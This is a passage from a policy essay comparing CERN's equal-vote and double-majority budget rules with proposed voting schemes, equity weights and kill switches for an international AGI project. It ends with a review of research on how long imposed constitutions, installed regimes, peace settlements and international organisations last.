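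Members pay only for the programmes they join, although each must join at least one of the basic ones. In 1968 Britain declined to help build a much larger accelerator, but it joined the project at the end of 1970 after engineers had produced a cheaper design. A member can also leave CERN altogether at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, unless it has promised to stay in a programme for longer.

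Every CERN member can block an amendment to the founding treaty, a power that only the five permanent members of the Security Council have over the UN Charter. This veto stops smaller states from voting away a large contributor's rights, but it also protects equal voting. Germany, for example, could not get weighted votes written into the Convention unless every other member, including Estonia, accepted them.

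### What equal votes mean in money

CERN's *Member States' Contributions* puts the members' total for 2026 at about 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Each member state has one vote, but their shares of this total differ widely.

| Group of members | Votes out of 25 | Share of contributions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 13 smallest payers | 13 | 12.5 |
| 17 smallest payers | 17 | 22.7 |
| Germany, Britain, France and Italy | 4 | 58.1 |

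Under the Convention alone, the 13 smallest payers could decide ordinary matters while paying an eighth of the costs. The 17 smallest, who make up two-thirds of all members, could approve a new programme and pass a budget for which the other eight would pay 77 percent. The four largest payers could not block them, because that would take nine votes.

Nothing like this seems to happen in practice, because the Council tries to reach consensus. Large payers also no longer have to rely on the goodwill of small ones.

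### The second count

CERN's Finance Committee, in which every member has a representative, examines the budget before the Council votes on it. The committee also looks for consensus, but if it has to vote on a budget recommendation, its terms of reference (CERN, 2022) require a *double majority*, one of states and one of financial contributions.

Two-thirds of the states voting must be in favour. Let F be the share of all contributions that these states pay, and P the share paid by all the states present. The recommendation also needs

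F ≥ 0.70P and F ≥ 51 percent.

When every member attends, the supporters must together pay at least 70 percent of the budget. The 51 percent test matters only if the absent members pay more than about 27 percent of the budget. Abstentions count as votes against in the 70 percent test, so a government can help block a budget without openly opposing it.

The next table uses the 2026 shares and assumes that all 25 members are present.

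| Members not in favour | Their share (%) | Everyone else's share (%) | Result of the money count |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Germany | 20.44 | 79.56 | Passes |
| Germany and Spain | 27.46 | 72.54 | Passes |
| Britain and France | 28.04 | 71.96 | Passes |
| Germany and Italy | 30.08 | 69.92 | Fails |
| Germany and France | 33.40 | 66.60 | Fails |
| Germany and Britain | 35.52 | 64.48 | Fails |

Germany can't block a recommendation alone, but it can with any one of the next three largest payers. No two states can do so without Germany. Small states can still block a budget by numbers, because it needs a two-thirds majority of states. If all 25 vote, nine votes against are enough, and the nine smallest payers contribute only 5.8 percent of the money.

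Other matters have a lower financial threshold or none. The annual financial statements and changes to the pension fund's rules need the support of states that pay 51 percent of all contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5 percent, so they cannot quite block these alone. A simple majority of states is enough to award contracts.

Legally, each state still has one vote in the Council, and the Council need not follow the committee's advice. But CERN's 2002 *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* stated that the Council had not in practice contradicted the committee's recommendations and that this should continue. CERN's members thus gave large contributors a financial veto without amending the Convention, which would have required unanimity. *High Modernity in Geneva* credits equal voting with steering CERN away from the politics of financial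 weight, but the committee's rules suggest that equal voting has been less successful at this than at keeping financial weight out of the treaty.

### Why large payers wanted more protection

The Council first adopted a double majority on 20 December 1991, according to the dates in CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA*. At the same session it passed a resolution on its next big machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and admitted Czechoslovakia. After the Cold War ended, CERN grew from 14 members in 1990 to 19 by 1994. The new members got full votes long before they paid full contributions. Europhysics News' *Europhysics Notes* (1992) reported that Czechoslovakia would pay 1.3 million Swiss francs a year until 1995.

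Large payers were therefore facing their biggest bill in decades as their share of the votes was shrinking. Any one of them could have vetoed a new member, but the double majority let them accept enlargement without giving up control of spending. This explanation of the 1991 decision is an inference from its timing. CERN's December 1994 draft of a revised rule gave the official reason, which was that financial decisions should be "satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions".

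The LHC vote showed that large contributors had little to fear from a simple count of states. On 24 June 1994, CERN (1994) announced that 17 of the 19 members had voted for the collider. A two-thirds majority required only 13 votes, although five of the 17 governments still had to confirm theirs. Germany and Britain, two of the large contributors, said they were committed to the project but not yet ready to vote, so the Council kept the session open for them.

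Britain and Germany were unhappy about how members would share the cost. Down To Earth's *Clashes over collider's financing resolved* reports that pressure grew on the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay a premium because they expected to benefit most. In July a British minister told the House of Lords that the hosts seemed willing to consider a premium, and that voting for higher spending was "sensitive" (Hansard, 1994).

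The Council approved the LHC by consensus on 16 December 1994. Foà (1995), in *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge*, put the host states' special contribution at about 200 million francs. Germany, which was paying for reunification, kept its discounted share of 22.5 percent until the end of 1998. Members' contributions would not rise with inflation for three years, and would then rise by only 1 percent a year. CERN (1994) planned for inflation of 2 percent, so the freeze alone would cut the real value of the contributions by about 6 percent. To stay within this budget, CERN would build the collider in two stages and reach full energy only in 2008, unless non-members supplied enough money to build it in one stage.

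The package also raised the financial threshold for budget recommendations to 70 percent, from the two-thirds proposed in the draft. On 2026 shares, the higher threshold lets Germany and Italy block a budget together, which they could not do at two-thirds.

In June 2002, members extended the double majority to most of the committee's other business at the 51 percent level. The draft resolution cited expected growth in membership as one reason and said the extension would last until CERN finished building the LHC. Small states were accepting what looked like a temporary limit on their power. The LHC started up in 2008, but the 51 percent rule was still in the committee's terms of reference in 2022.

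### Germany and the next collider

CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring 91 kilometres around that would cost about €16 billion in its first form. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said publicly that it could not afford its expected contribution of €4 billion to €5 billion, and three other members told Research Professional News that they were undecided. But the German particle physics community gave the collider its highest priority in its statement on CERN's future strategy.

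Germany could not block the collider alone. If CERN treats the collider as a project outside its regular medium-term plan, the committee's recommendation will need two-thirds of all members and the 70 percent financial majority. Germany would need Italy, France or Britain to join it to prevent that financial majority. But even if Germany were outvoted, it might not contribute, since a state need not join every programme. If the other 24 members had to cover Germany's normal share, each would pay about 26 percent more for the collider, and some might then drop out too.

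On 22 May 2026 the Council voted unanimously for a strategy that made the collider the preferred next project. Germany could support this without committing any money, because CERN (2026) left the decision to build until 2028 and told its managers to develop "a financially feasible funding plan" first. If the full machine proves unaffordable, the strategy recommends a reduced version.

CERN has since looked for money beyond its members' regular contributions. Fountas (2026), in *Regrouping for success*, lists €860 million in private pledges and €3 billion in a draft European Union budget. Together these would cover about a quarter of the project's cost, if EU governments approve the draft. Fountas, the Council's president, also writes that certain unnamed members asked for more information before they could approve the project. CERN's managers agreed to compare the options on paper, but the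 Council did not support developing an alternative in parallel.

Germany's doubts were still a problem for the project in October 2026, when WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was urging European governments to pay for it. As in 1994, the disagreement has not led to a decisive vote. Germany, a large contributor, has said what it can't afford, and CERN is looking for a design and budget that Germany might accept. Small states have less influence over the biggest decisions than equal voting suggests, but German reluctance alone has not stopped the project.

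### Why the system has lasted

In seven decades only two members have left CERN. Yugoslavia withdrew in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 but returned in 1983. Britain considered leaving in the 1980s and prompted an international review of the laboratory's costs, but it remained a member. Turney reports in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that the review was highly critical of CERN's management but did not find savings that would persuade Britain to stay.

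Flexibility about money has helped CERN. When Spain fell 148 million francs behind in 1992 and 1993, the other members let it repay the debt through bank loans and cut its contributions by an average of 23 percent over five years. *High Modernity in Geneva* describes such concessions as part of a culture of consensus and mutual accommodation, and describes that culture as being as important as the formal rules.

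Sharing the cost among many governments may also protect a project when one of them changes its mind. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which was already under construction and would have been more powerful than the LHC. CERN approved the LHC 14 months later. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) attributes the different outcomes to CERN's willingness to see its project through, even though this meant losing about 800 permanent jobs. But a national parliament in Europe that wanted to cancel the LHC would also have had to persuade other governments or break its own commitment.

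National laboratories closed their accelerators or never built new ones, which left physicists with fewer and fewer places to go. By the time the LHC was running, CERN had what *High Modernity in Geneva* calls a "de facto monopoly in advanced particle physics research". So an institution with equal voting can hold a monopoly for a long time. But CERN's monopoly gives it hardly any power over other people, and an AI monopoly would lack several of the conditions that make CERN's voting rules tolerable.

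CERN must publish its results or make them generally available. A government that loses a vote, or never joined, can read the same papers as everyone else. CERN even gave away the World Wide Web, which it developed to help physicists share information. An outvoted member therefore loses little beyond its contribution. An AI monopoly could publish some of its safety research, but not the weights of its best models.

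The Convention also forbids work for military purposes, so members need not worry that a majority will use the laboratory to threaten them. Even so, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council decided in December 2023 to end CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus. Neither country was a member, and the break had little effect on anyone's security. Governments could not separate frontier AI from military power as easily, because a model that can write software or plan operations for civilians can also do so for an army.

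Leaving CERN may be painful for a country's physicists, but it has little effect on the country's economy or defence, and the government stops paying after a year or two. A large payer can therefore use the possibility of leaving to get better terms, and a small one can leave if the costs become too high. A country could not escape an AI monopoly with a decisive lead by leaving it.

CERN has also never had a member that could outspend all the others. The United States contributed around half a billion dollars to the LHC without joining. Its economy is roughly six times the size of Germany's, so under the income formula it would owe about 55 percent of an enlarged CERN budget, unless the Council capped its share. It would have one of 26 votes in the Council, but it could block any Finance Committee recommendation that required a financial majority. *High Modernity in Geneva* warns that American,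 Chinese or Japanese membership would upset the balance for this reason. CERN can manage without the United States and China as members, but it would be much harder for an AI monopoly to do so.

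## What each voting rule would do inside an AI monopoly

MacAskill's nine founding countries are a hard case for any voting rule because the American economy is larger than the other eight combined ($32.6 trillion against $22.6 trillion in the IMF's 2026 GDP estimates). A rule that works at CERN, where no member comes close to outspending the rest combined, can have a very different effect in this group.

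### Four rules for the same nine founders

If ordinary decisions need a majority and major decisions need two-thirds, then under equal voting five founders must agree to an ordinary decision and six to a major one.

Under MacAskill's equity weights, votes are proportional to shares in the project. The United States gets 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders together get 15 percent. Countries in good standing share 10 percent, and later buyers can purchase the remaining 23 percent. If only the founders vote on the first day, the United States holds 52 of the 67 percentage points of voting equity, or 77.6 percent of the votes. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

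The double majority's thresholds come from CERN's Finance Committee. An ordinary decision needs five founders who together pay 51 percent of contributions, and a major one needs six who together pay 70 percent. Contributions here are proportional to GDP, a close substitute for the national income that CERN uses.

Under the named vetoes, the three largest economies (the United States, Germany and Japan) can each block a major decision but not an ordinary one.

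| Rule | Who can pass an ordinary decision | Who can block it | Who must agree to release a model | Who can block the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Any five founders | Any five | Any six | Any four |
| Equity weights | The US alone | The US alone | The US and any five others | The US alone, or any four others |
| Double majority | The US and any four others | The US alone, or any five others | The US and any five others | The US alone, or any four others |
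| Named vetoes | Any five founders | Any five | Any six, if no veto holder objects | The US, Germany or Japan alone, or any four founders |

Releasing a model takes six founders under every rule, partly because every rule uses the same two-thirds threshold. But the number of states needed is a poor measure of control. Under equal voting, the other founders could release a model over American objections, and New Zealand would have the same vote as an economy 119 times its size. The United States would probably refuse to join on those terms.

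The vetoes have a different weakness. Japan gets one and Britain doesn't, although Japan's economy is less than 2 percent larger. A small change in exchange rates could make Britain's economy the larger one, but the treaty would still name Japan as the veto holder.

For major decisions, the equity weights and the double majority are the same rule. The next table shows why. MacAskill doesn't divide the 15 percent among the smaller founders, so the last column splits it by GDP.

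| Founder | Share of founders' GDP (%) | Share of founders' equity (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 59.1 | 77.6 |
| Germany | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| Japan | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Britain | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Canada | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| South Korea | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Australia | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Netherlands | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| New Zealand | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Germany, the largest payer in CERN's 2026 budget, contributes 20.4 percent and needs a partner to block spending. The United States would contribute 59.1 percent of the AI monopoly's budget, so it could meet the 51 percent test alone, and the other founders together could not meet it. Even with only the five smallest founders as partners, the United States would have 74.5 percent, enough for the 70 percent test. The only effect of the financial count would therefore be to give the United States a veto.

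The founders could weaken that veto by capping the American contribution, which CERN's Convention allows for individual programmes. To remove the veto over major decisions, they would have to set the cap at 30 percent or lower. With a 30 percent cap, the other eight would pay 70 percent of the costs instead of 41 percent, which would add about $290 billion to their bill for a $1 trillion training run.

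### Which decisions count as ordinary

The double majority and the equity weights differ on ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone under MacAskill's plan. Forethought regards this as the core of the proposal. Other countries would influence a few important decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. This would speed up decisions and give the United States more reason to join.

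Much depends on which decisions count as major. In Forethought's draft treaty, these include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the AI's constitution (the written principles that guide its behaviour), deploying a model and releasing its weights. Retraining a model counts only if it changes those limits. Members would agree on a safety policy for AI development by a two-thirds vote, but within that policy the United States could apparently start a training run, or refuse to pause one, without anyone else's vote. The chance to pause is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting a monopoly.

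A two-thirds rule also makes it harder to fix or withdraw a bad model once it is in use. If members discovered that the model's constitution favoured one country, changing the limits would take the votes of the United States and five others. Four founders that benefited from the flaw could block the change. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea could do so with 11 percent of the founders' GDP. The founders could avoid this by making it easier to withdraw a model than to deploy one.

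### Shares without votes

The American share of the votes would change as others bought equity. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent but would get no votes, and the draft treaty doesn't specify whether their shares would count towards the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority. The draft also doesn't make clear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes, because it mentions influence over decisions only in its list of membership benefits.

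The table is based on the assumption that shares without votes drop out of the total. If V is the percentage of equity that counts, the United States has 52/V of the votes, so it reaches two-thirds alone when V is 78 or less.

| Who buys the 23 percent | Does the 10 percent carry votes? | V | American share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| States | Yes | 100 | 52.0 |
| States | No | 90 | 57.8 |
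| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5 |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6 |

If states bought all the available equity and every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points for a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so it would need the votes of nearly all of them or of some later buyers. If companies bought the equity instead, the United States would need no one else's votes. The American government could bring this about without spending anything, by encouraging American companies to buy shares before foreign governments did.

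Only the requirement for six founders would then restrain the United States. MacAskill includes it in his summary of the plan, but the draft treaty requires just two-thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight, since he wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. If governments signed the draft as written and companies held the 23 percent, the United States could by itself release model weights, decide which countries were in good standing and amend the treaty.

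Countries that joined later would have the opposite problem. China could buy the entire 23 percent and still be unable to block a major decision, which takes more than a third of the votes, and it wouldn't count towards the six founders. China would do better under the double majority if it paid in proportion to GDP. Its contribution would be 28 percent, so it could block a major decision with one partner such as Australia. The American contribution would fall to 42 percent, and the United States would lose its veto over ordinary decisions. That might make membership more attractive to China, but it would also give the United States a reason to keep China out.

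### Why fix the weights

Forethought recommends fixed voting weights because AGI could make populations grow very fast. A country might create digital citizens or raise children with artificial wombs and robots. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take control. Automatic adjustment could, however, keep votes from falling behind changes in the world economy, as IMF votes have.

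Votes based on GDP would have the same weakness. Suppose a member starts with 2 percent of the votes, and AGI doubles its economy every year while the others stay the same size. After t years, its share is

2 × 2ᵗ / (2 × 2ᵗ + 98).

This comes to 40 percent after five years and 57 percent after six. MacAskill considers a one-year doubling time a real possibility in an intelligence explosion, though no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast.

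The monopoly's own decisions could make automatic vote weights more dangerous. Intelsat could tie votes to satellite use because no member could gain global dominance by making more telephone calls. An AI monopoly would decide which members got the models and chips that drove growth. A majority could direct them to its own economies and gain votes as a result, making its control harder to challenge.

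Fixed weights prevent this but become more unfair over time. After six years, the member in the example would produce 57 percent of the group's output and still have 2 percent of the votes. Forethought acknowledges this tension. The weights would also be unequal from the start. India, the most populous country, would get a little under 1 percent of the equity from the 10 percent for countries in good standing. The United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people, would have 52 percent.

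In Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another edition of the plan, MacAskill argues that these weights may be the best feasible option, assuming the project needs the United States and the United States wouldn't accept less influence. He also argues that equal voting would be unfair in another way, because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

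Forethought makes the more ambitious argument that the long-term loss from leaving most people out may be small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. This may be a reasonable way to judge the variety of moral views that reach the board, but it is a poor guide to how the board would treat the people left out, since nine governments with varied views could still agree to keep most of the benefits for themselves.

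One compromise would be to limit how fast the voting weights can change. If no member could gain more than one percentage point a year, the fast-growing country would have at most 8 percent of the votes after six years. The other members would have time to respond, but the fast-growing country would still have good reason to feel cheated.

### What a renegotiation date can repair

MacAskill's interim terms would come up for renegotiation up to five years after AGI, when members would know more about what they were governing and could use AGI to help design permanent rules. A deadline could also help them correct mistakes that nobody wants to keep, such as an unclear rule about company shares.

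It would be much less useful for taking power away from a member that wanted to keep it. The draft treaty has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline. If the old terms continued and replacing them took two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block every alternative, because it would have more than a third of the votes in every case in the table.

The founders could instead agree that the nine would get equal votes if the talks failed. The United States would then have a strong reason to reach an agreement, but the other eight might stall because they preferred the default. The United States could foresee this and refuse to sign, or sign and take control before the deadline. The stakes would also rise while everyone waited. If the economy doubled every year after AGI, it would be 32 times as large after five years.

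Intelsat's interim rules used a much shorter deadline to deal with disagreement. Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members, which required some European support. For some decisions, the requirement dropped after 60 days to 8.5 points, which the United States could reach without Europe. An AI monopoly could give members two months to object to a training run without letting them block it indefinitely. The rule would work badly for releasing model weights, because a release can't be reversed.

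### Control through open investment

Bostrom's open global investment model would give countries influence through shares in a company instead of votes in a treaty organisation. He is neutral on whether one company or several should develop AGI. Only the one-company version would create a monopoly, and cooperating governments could help the company by subsidising it and restricting its competitors' access to chips.

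Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be more inclusive than an American government project, which would exclude nearly 96 percent of the world's people from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of 0.96.

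The comparison is about ownership, but votes could be far more concentrated. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom wants profits and votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests reserving the stronger shares for key parties and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A rival country could then own 20 percent of the company and have almost no control over it.

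The American government would also keep a veto however the shareholders voted, because it could pass laws to stop the company from training or deploying a model. Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to close its own projects in favor of an intergovernmental project than in favor of an American company.

His best argument for shares is that American law protects them better than it protects international agreements. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and it has broken less formal promises too. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War that atomic cooperation would continue afterwards, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off. But the constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

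Compensation is a weak remedy for a country that wanted control. Bostrom himself cites the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States promised to the Sioux by treaty and then seized in 1876–77. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A government that lost its shares in an AGI company might likewise get a payment but no say over superintelligence.

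Wei Dai, who had declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, objected to Bostrom that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for AI companies' founders and early investors. Dai thought these people had made an existential catastrophe more likely. Governments could tax some of the windfall, but the founders might keep their extra votes.

### Whether votes bind the country with the hardware

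France and Switzerland could seize CERN's collider but would gain little from it, whereas a country that seized an AGI project's data centres might gain everything the project was meant to produce. MacAskill's proposal would put half of the data centres in the United States, which could then ignore a lost vote unless the other founders could enforce the result.

His kill switches would do this, but they would also in effect change the voting rule to unanimity, whatever the project's treaty required. If each founder's leader could shut down the data centres alone, every founder could veto any decision, including the ordinary ones that the United States is supposed to control.

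Bostrom describes a switch that could match a voting rule more closely. Each of M countries would have a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while at least N messages kept arriving. Stopping them would therefore take

M − N + 1 countries.

With eight foreign founders and N set at 3, six would have to withhold their messages to stop the project, so one nervous government couldn't stop it alone. The United States couldn't keep the project running just by blocking the others' messages.

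It might instead remove the part of the machine that checks the messages. Engineers would have to make that part very hard to remove or bypass, even for a government that controls the building and has an advanced AI to help. The other founders would also need to install and test the switch before the project trained a model powerful enough to defeat it.

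## Whether imposed arrangements last: the statistical record

If the other founders never get a working switch, the leading country could write the monopoly's rules alone. Nobody has data on imposed AI rules, but researchers have measured how long imposed constitutions, governments and peace terms lasted. Imposed constitutions and governments have tended to be short-lived, while findings on peace after decisive victory are more favourable to imposition. Studies of why international organisations cease to exist are less useful here because they don't record whether a powerful state dictated the founding terms.

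### How researchers measure survival

Averaging the lifespans of defunct organisations alone underestimates how long organisations last, because the longest-lived ones often still exist. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) found that defunct organisations had lasted 23 years on average. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra 2020) used a smaller sample and estimated a median survival time of about 65 years. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted the years that surviving organisations had completed so far.

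Survival analysis is the set of methods for using such unfinished lives. At each age, researchers divide the number of deaths by the number of organisations still under observation. The result is the *hazard*, the risk of dying at that age. If dᵢ of nᵢ organisations die at age i, the chance of surviving past age t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

Suppose a study follows ten organisations and one dies in its first year. Another is only a year old when the study ends, so it leaves the count but is not treated as a death. If two of the remaining eight die in their second year, the chance of surviving two years is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5 percent.

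To compare different kinds of organisation, researchers often use a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard h₀(t) by a factor for each characteristic x:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx).

If x is 1 for organisations with a large staff and 0 for the rest, e^β is the hazard for the first group divided by the hazard for the second. A ratio of 0.5 means that organisations with a large staff have half the risk of ending at any given age, though they don't necessarily last twice as long.

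### Constitutions written under occupation

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, examined 42 constitutions that states adopted during a foreign occupation or within three years of its end. They started from 107 occupations of entire, previously independent countries, excluding colonies and UN missions. Only 26 of these produced a new constitution. Occupation constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with about 17 for all constitutions. Few outlasted the occupation, and half of those that did fell within two years of its end.

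They gave no margin of error for the four-year gap, and the constitutions' lifespans range from one year to 70. More than half of the 42 constitutions lasted seven years or less, so a few long-lived ones raise the average considerably. Their definition also depends on when a country adopted its constitution, not on who wrote it. Their list includes the French constitution of 1946, which French politicians wrote after the Germans had gone, but omits West Germany's Basic Law of 1949.

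Two of the constitutions they studied lasted longer than they expected. Their data ended when Iraq's 2005 constitution was a year old and Afghanistan's was two. The Afghan constitution lasted until the Taliban took power in 2021, and Iraq's was still in force 20 years after its adoption. Neither country has been peaceful, so a constitution's survival is weak evidence that it works well.

Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution lasts when it is *self-enforcing*. Even those who lose under it must prefer keeping it to risking a new one, and enough people must be ready to act together against a leader who breaks it. An occupier can prevent this readiness from developing, because citizens have little reason to risk their lives for rules that foreign troops will defend. Cuba's 1902 constitution let the United States intervene if the country's democratic institutions failed, and rival factions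 tried to bring the Americans in on their side instead of compromising.

The Dominican Republic's 1924 constitution shows what can happen after an enforcer leaves. American forces withdrew that year after an eight-year occupation. In 1927, supporters of President Horacio Vásquez amended the constitution to extend his term. The dispute over his staying in office helped Rafael Trujillo, commander of the American-trained army, seize power in 1930.

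### Japan and West Germany

Japan's constitution is the best-known exception. In February 1946 the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who led the occupation, wrote a draft in about a week and told the Japanese government to work from it. Japanese officials still obtained a second chamber of parliament and removed a clause that gave the state ultimate ownership of all land. Elkins and colleagues compared the rights in the final text with those in 63 other constitutions of the time. Japan's 1889 constitution was the closest match, and the American one came sixth.

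The terms also gave each side in Japanese politics something to protect. The left valued Article 9, which renounces war, and the right valued the emperor's continued place as head of the nation. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party governed almost continuously from 1955 but could not gather the two-thirds majority in parliament it needed to amend the constitution. In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament while the opposition was absent. Mass protests followed, in which the Japanese public defended constitutional limits without an occupier's help. Kishi resigned, although the treaty survived.

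In 1948 the Western Allies ordered the West German state premiers to call a constitutional assembly and reviewed its work. But German politicians wrote the Basic Law, and every state parliament except Bavaria's approved it. The Allies kept special powers until 1955.

Both countries were industrialised, had some experience of parliamentary government and wanted American protection from the Soviet Union. Their new rules lasted partly because the defeated countries helped to write them and later had reasons to keep them. An AI leader could copy that approach, but its position would then rest partly on consent rather than on imposition alone.

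### Governments installed by foreign powers

Downes (2023) collected cases of foreign-imposed regime change from the past two centuries in *Catastrophic Success*. According to a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, he divided them into those that only replaced a leader, those that also built new institutions, and those that restored an earlier regime. He found that regime change makes civil war more likely in the target country, makes its leaders more likely to lose power violently, and does not reduce conflict between the target and the intervening state.

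Downes offers two main explanations. A defeated army may scatter with its weapons and fight on as an insurgency. The new leader must also satisfy both a foreign sponsor and a domestic public, which usually want different things. In *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, Downes (2021) argues that new leaders are most likely to be removed violently when the intervener replaces the leader but pays little attention to the institutions that would support the new one.

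More than 40 percent of the target countries had a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an excerpt from one of his essays. If the figure rests on about 100 cases, its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. It is also a raw rate, so it includes any civil wars that would have happened without intervention.

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes studied 70 regime changes in the twentieth century to see whether democracy followed. Even when interveners held elections and reformed institutions, they had little success unless the country was already economically developed, socially homogeneous and experienced in representative government. According to a Belfer Center policy brief on the research, weak or poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

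The targets of an AI monopoly could be very different from those in the historical record. China is industrialised and has a strong state, so its government might be able to carry out imposed terms reliably if it accepted them, but the same strengths would help it resist. An AI monopoly might also leave foreign governments in office and only restrict their data centres. Even then, a government that enforced the restrictions would have to satisfy both the monopoly and its own public, like the installed leaders Downes studied, and its opponents could accuse it of serving a foreign power.

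### Peace after victory and after negotiation

Research on whether wars resume is more favourable to imposed arrangements. In *Peace Time* (2004), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. She recorded whether each war ended in a victory or a draw, and separately measured the strength of any agreement, including demilitarised zones and peacekeepers. Peace lasted longer after a decisive victory than after a draw, and strong agreements also helped. The 48 ceasefires provide less evidence than 48 independent cases would, because some involve the same enemies fighting again.

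Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen reached a less hopeful conclusion about agreements in *Making and Keeping the Peace* (2005). Ceasefires were more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. They were more stable when results on the battlefield had consistently favoured one side, because both sides had a clearer idea of what another war would bring. Werner and Yuen found little evidence that a strong agreement could make up for the damage from outside pressure. In a 1999 study, Werner found that changes in relative power after a war were especially dangerous, since they gave one side a reason to demand new terms.

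In *Securing the Peace* (2010), Monica Duffy Toft compared civil wars since 1940 and found that they were less likely to resume after a military victory than after a negotiated settlement, particularly if the rebels had won. Her data include far fewer settlements than victories, so a few more failed or successful settlements could noticeably change the comparison.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of losers. Fortna's defeated states usually kept a government and an army, whereas the losers of Toft's civil wars might have neither. Governments and rebels also tend to negotiate when neither can win, which leaves both sides armed after the settlement. Comparing settlements with victories therefore partly measures whether the loser could still fight. Agreements might help a great deal in the difficult cases where people use them and still have a worse record than victories.

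Researchers also count different outcomes. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter found in 2008 that peace between former enemies lasted longer when the victor had installed a new government, but Downes found no general reduction in conflict between intervener and target. Lo and his colleagues studied only the aftermath of wars between states, when the loser was often too weak to fight, while Downes also included governments that foreigners had overthrown without a war. Neither result conflicts with Downes's finding on civil wars, because a victor can be at peace with a government that is fighting its own people.

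People may also suffer greatly even when war does not resume. Roy Licklider found in 1995 that negotiated settlements of civil wars broke down more often than victories did, but that in wars over identity, mass killing followed victories more often than settlements. A leader with overwhelming AI might similarly prevent any war against itself without treating the losers well.

### Why international organisations die

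Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 international organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Nearly half of those 218 had merged with another organisation or passed their work to a successor, so closure did not always mean that cooperation had failed.

In her Cox model, each additional member is associated with a hazard about 3 percent lower, and ten more members with a hazard 27 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval about 20 to 34 percent). But she counted an organisation's members when it died or, if it survived, in 2015. Successful organisations attract members, as she acknowledges, and survivors have had longer to do so. An organisation that a few states founded and that later grew would count as large, so the estimate can't separate the narrow-coalition route from the consent route.

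Openness seems to have helped organisations survive the First World War. Four of the 24 organisations open to all states died in or soon after the war, compared with 12 of the 23 that restricted membership. But many of the restricted ones were European, and their members were fighting one another. She writes that open organisations survive better over the whole period, but the estimates in her full model have the opposite sign. One possible reason is that membership rules are correlated with an organisation's region and size, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

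Debre and Dijkstra studied design more closely in a sample of 150 organisations. By 2014, 36 had ceased to exist, 16 had been replaced by a successor, nine had become part of another organisation and 89 still existed. They found that neither the number of members nor the distribution of power among them had a clear effect on survival.

They found that having more than 50 staff reduced the hazard of death by about 89 percent, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 41 to 98 percent. Only four of the large organisations died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. A large staff can find new work for an organisation and lobby for its survival. But powerful states may also pay for large staffs mainly in organisations they already want to keep, so hiring more people would not necessarily save an AI monopoly.

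Their other results bear on how founders should write the rules.

| Feature | Estimated effect on the risk of death |
|---|---|
| Provision for amending or ending the treaty | 25 percent lower, but anywhere from 75 percent lower to more than double |
| Majority voting, in the first decade | Higher than under consensus |
| Majority voting, after about 13 years | Lower than under consensus |

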